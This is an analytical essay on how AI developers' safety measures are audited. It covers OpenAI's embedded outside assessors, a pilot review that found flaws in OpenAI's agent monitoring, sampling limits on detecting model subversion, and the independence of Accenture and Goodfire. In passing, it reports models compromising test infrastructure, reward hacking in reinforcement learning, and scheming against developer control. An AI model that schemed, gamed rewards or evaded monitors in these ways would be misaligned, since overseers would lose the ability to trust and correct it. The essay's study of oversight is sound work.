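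Measuring one risk more accurately sometimes increases another. OpenAI had good reason to switch off safeguards during ExploitGym, because a test with them on would have understated what the models could do in a cyberattack. But switching them off also removed protection against the models' own behaviour. OpenAI later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure during the test when run with the instructions and software setup that ChatGPT users get. A cyber team would want the most accurate test, while a loss-of-control team would want the safest one. A common core could require a stronger sandbox whenever testers turn safeguards off, and refer the case to executives or the board committee if the two teams still disagreed.

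## Can outside auditors make up for a combined internal body?

The main weakness of a combined body is that it judges its own work. Outside auditors can correct this, but only for the safety measures they get to examine, and they leave when the audit ends. Of the four outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026, the longest with a stated duration lasts four months, and each covers only a few questions, so a permanent internal auditor would still have plenty to do.

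### How much an outsider has to see

If a combined body writes the test for the biological weapons classifier and then vouches for it, an outside auditor may still spot gaps. The auditor may know ways of disguising dangerous requests that nobody at the company has thought of, especially after seeing other developers' classifiers. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, its questions exposed an error that the internal reviewers had apparently shared. The developer's executives also can't cut an outside auditor's salary or move the auditor to another team.

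However, outsiders can catch flaws only in the work they examine. Take a combined body that misses 20 per cent of flaws, and an outside auditor who would reduce that to 10 per cent by checking everything. If the auditor examines a share c of the safety measures, and flaws are equally common in all of them, the share of flaws that escape is:

c × 10% + (1 − c) × 20%

An outside auditor who examines a quarter of the measures therefore lets 17.5 per cent of flaws escape. In the earlier example of two separate internal teams with some shared blind spots, 12 per cent escaped. To match that, the outside auditor would have to examine four-fifths of the measures. These figures are illustrative, and an auditor who chose the most dangerous measures would do more good than the formula implies. Still, a company that wants an outside auditor to replace its internal auditors needs a very broad audit.

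### Checking repairs after the auditors leave

OpenAI piloted an outside review of its monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report. This is good evidence that outsiders can find faults in monitoring that a company's own staff missed.

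OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An internal auditor would normally check them. At a company with a combined body, the people who had overlooked the vulnerabilities would also certify that engineers had fixed them. A board could avoid this quite cheaply by paying the outside auditors to repeat their attacks.

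OpenAI also expanded the monitoring system while the researchers were studying it, and their assessment covers the system as it stood on or before 21 July. Anyone who relied on their report in October would have needed somebody inside the company to explain which findings still applied.

OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The outsiders had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and not to disclose the redacted material themselves. They expect more transparency next time. A similar problem arose in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which the investigators had only six days on site. Redwood Research reports that the investigators thought OpenAI had redacted important information, and that the two sides could not agree on how the published text should describe it.

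### In-house, shared or outsourced audit

A company can also bring outsiders into its internal audit function. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff one and favour what they call co-sourcing, which combines an internal head of audit with outside specialists. The table gives their ratings, in which a lower risk is better.

| Risk | In-house | Shared | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts about independence | Medium | Low | Low |
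| Gaps in expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Leaks of sensitive information | Low | Medium | High |
| Cost and inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

In-house auditors get to know the systems well and can follow a repair over several months, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. An outsourced firm can start quickly with methods it has used elsewhere, but it knows less about how the developer's systems work in practice. The developer must also either give the firm very sensitive information or restrict its audit.

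The shared arrangement can limit leaks by letting only employees see the most sensitive material, while the outside specialists work from employees' answers to structured questions. Gomez and colleagues give the example of METR's 2025 sabotage review, in which METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a list of assumptions. The danger is that an answer may be wrong, as one of Anthropic's first answers was in that review.

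These ratings assume that the head of audit is independent of the teams that the auditors check, but in a combined body that person also runs the monitoring. They could hire an excellent cyberattack specialist and never ask anyone to look at the biological test set. The shared arrangement would then keep its advantage in expertise but lose much of its advantage in independence. To prevent this, the board could choose the specialists and decide what they examine.

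The "low" rating for doubts about an outsourced firm's independence is also conditional. Gomez and colleagues warn that a firm may sell consultancy or software to the company it audits, and say that people see the market for AI audits as a "wild west".

### How much confidence an audit can give

Outside audits of the same classifier can differ greatly in how much they prove. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to distinguish such audits. The scale runs from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

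Near the bottom of this scale, an audit of the classifier might last a month and use logs that the developer supplies. Near the top, auditors might draw their own samples from live traffic throughout the year, with technical protections that stop the developer from altering the records. Higher levels cost more and expose more of the company's secrets. For a low-risk model, a month-long audit may be enough if the staff are honest and the logs are good.

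A company with a combined internal body needs a higher-level outside audit than one with separate internal auditors. At the lower levels, outside auditors must largely trust the records they receive. That trust is fairly reasonable if separate internal auditors have already tested the records. In a combined body, the records come from the same team whose judgement the outside auditors are supposed to replace, and that team may not know, for example, that its logs leave out one version of the model.

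### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments later that month. OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would work inside the company.

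Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that develops tools for understanding models' behaviour. Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. The table combines OpenAI's and the assessors' descriptions of the work.

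| Assessor | Task | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
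| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly assess its monitors again | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run | Not stated | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
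| Goodfire | Monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not stated | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some published as the work progresses |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The Hugging Face incident suggested that this training can also reward a model for getting answers by the wrong methods, so METR has a good reason to examine it.

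OpenAI has divided the work by question among four assessors, so each can concentrate on what it knows best, but none is responsible for the whole. OpenAI describes the assessments as focused on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so none of the four is due to test whether a classifier for users' biological requests works. Perhaps the most basic job of an auditor is to check whether a developer follows its own safety practices and commitments, and Mowshowitz points out on his blog thezvi that none of the four does this for OpenAI.

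METR's possible second assessment comes closest to an audit of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two organisations had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the agreements. In the first assessment, METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

OpenAI also connects the agreements with the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord's outside auditor is meant to cover biosecurity and cybersecurity controls as well, so OpenAI seems to need either another assessor or broader agreements to meet that commitment in full.

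### What four months can establish

In October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and the company would detect a model reasoning about it. Apollo Research argued that evaluators need deep and persistent access to verify them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) then described its agreement with OpenAI, which covers the same four subjects but lasts only four months.

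The claim about internal use is especially hard to check, because a single attempt would disprove it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, explains that Apollo Research may see only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. Suppose it sees the records for 10 weeks out of 50, chosen at random. If models attempted subversion in just one of those 50 weeks, Apollo Research would have a one in five chance of seeing the relevant record. Even if they did so in three different weeks, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is only about a half:

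1 − (40 × 39 × 38) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 0.50

Apollo Research might find strong evidence of a problem in those ten weeks, but finding none would be only weak evidence about the other forty. Monitors who watch all year, and auditors who check that they do, have a much better chance of supporting the claim.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI is more useful for informing the company's directors than for informing the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report, and that Transluce can raise disagreements with the committee directly. Transluce can also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, but its public report can't include results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception only in an internal model, it could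 tell the directors but not the public.

At a developer with a combined body, informing the directors matters most. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine how test results affect decisions to release a model.

### Who may talk to the assessors

Outside auditors depend heavily on employees to tell them where to look. An engineer might mention that somebody had switched a monitor off for a week, something an outsider could spend months trying to discover from logs.

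OpenAI's rules make such conversations less useful. Apollo Research may have substantive discussions only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI first, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR. Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

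Some of these rules are reasonable. The engineer at lunch might be mistaken, and asking for confirmation protects the company from published rumours. Assessors also work with several developers, so they could carry trade secrets between them. But an employee who wants to report a superior probably won't if the assessor has to tell the company. These assessors therefore can't fully replace separate internal auditors when staff want to complain about the head of monitoring.

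Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, argued that assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

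Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team, and that it has set different terms for different assessors. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of this criticism. For example, Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, though Transluce says the checks cover security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

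The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes that all three were closely involved with that investigation, and that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. All three see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Another of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors still had to negotiate for small improvements in access.

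These accounts don't establish whether the researchers broke a reasonable confidentiality rule. The researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, and the company has an interest in defending its decision. But even a justified dismissal can make other employees nervous about talking to assessors, particularly if they don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an assessor and letting them take disputed cases to the board committee without going through their managers.

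### When an assessor has another job

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Goodfire will help find and correct unwanted behaviour during training and will publish some of its findings. Auditors usually keep these two roles apart. If Goodfire suggests a change to a training run and later describes how well aligned the resulting model is, it is reviewing its own work, even though it is a separate company.

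The arrangement may still be good for safety. Goodfire's methods could reveal problems that tests of a model's behaviour would miss, and OpenAI's researchers can act on them immediately. But the board shouldn't count Goodfire's report on a training run as independent assurance if Goodfire helped to correct that run. METR or Apollo Research could assess that run instead.

Goodfire also has commercial ties to the industry. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company in 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on a Chinese technology site, Goodfire's managers thought they could earn more in the long run by staying independent and selling to several AI developers. Anthropic also invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, a tiny amount compared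 with the reported offer. Because Goodfire hopes to sell its technology to OpenAI, it has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI.

Apollo Research has a weaker version of the same problem. It has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages a closely related behaviour. Testing a method compromises an auditor much less than designing it would. But if Apollo Research missed a flaw in the earlier work, it could easily do so again.

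### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the tasks as testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and checking their safeguards. Anthropic describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, which would let them follow decisions, speak to staff and verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. It says the details are still unsettled. As described, the role is closer to an internal auditor's than the outside roles in any of OpenAI's four agreements.

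Accenture also has a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help other firms use Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Faculty's evaluators found a serious safety problem in Claude, publishing the finding could hurt their colleagues' sales. Accenture could separate the two groups of staff, but they would still belong to the same company and share its profits.

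Outside auditors may also depend financially on the developer they evaluate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report, says that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, though it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pool. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. An evaluator with that much at stake may hesitate to write something that could end the relationship, even if its fee does not depend on its findings.

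On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. They set three minimum conditions for an evaluating organisation:

- No developer of the most advanced AI models owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with those developers.
- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

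Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Goodfire may fail it too, depending on how much it sells to AI developers. Transluce is in a better position because OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace but does not otherwise pay it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic is discussing a role for METR that METR would fund itself. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

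Even an unpaid assessor depends on developers' cooperation. Transluce needs OpenAI's cooperation for the 2027 follow-up, and METR needs developers to keep inviting it. Paying assessors from a pooled fund would not remove this dependence if each company could still choose its assessor and decide what to show it.

Using several evaluators should make each one less dependent on a single company. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* notes that the agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in others and Accenture can work for other developers. A board with a combined internal body could go further by hiring the evaluator directly, for a fixed term that executives can't shorten, and having it report to the directors before anyone in management sees a draft.
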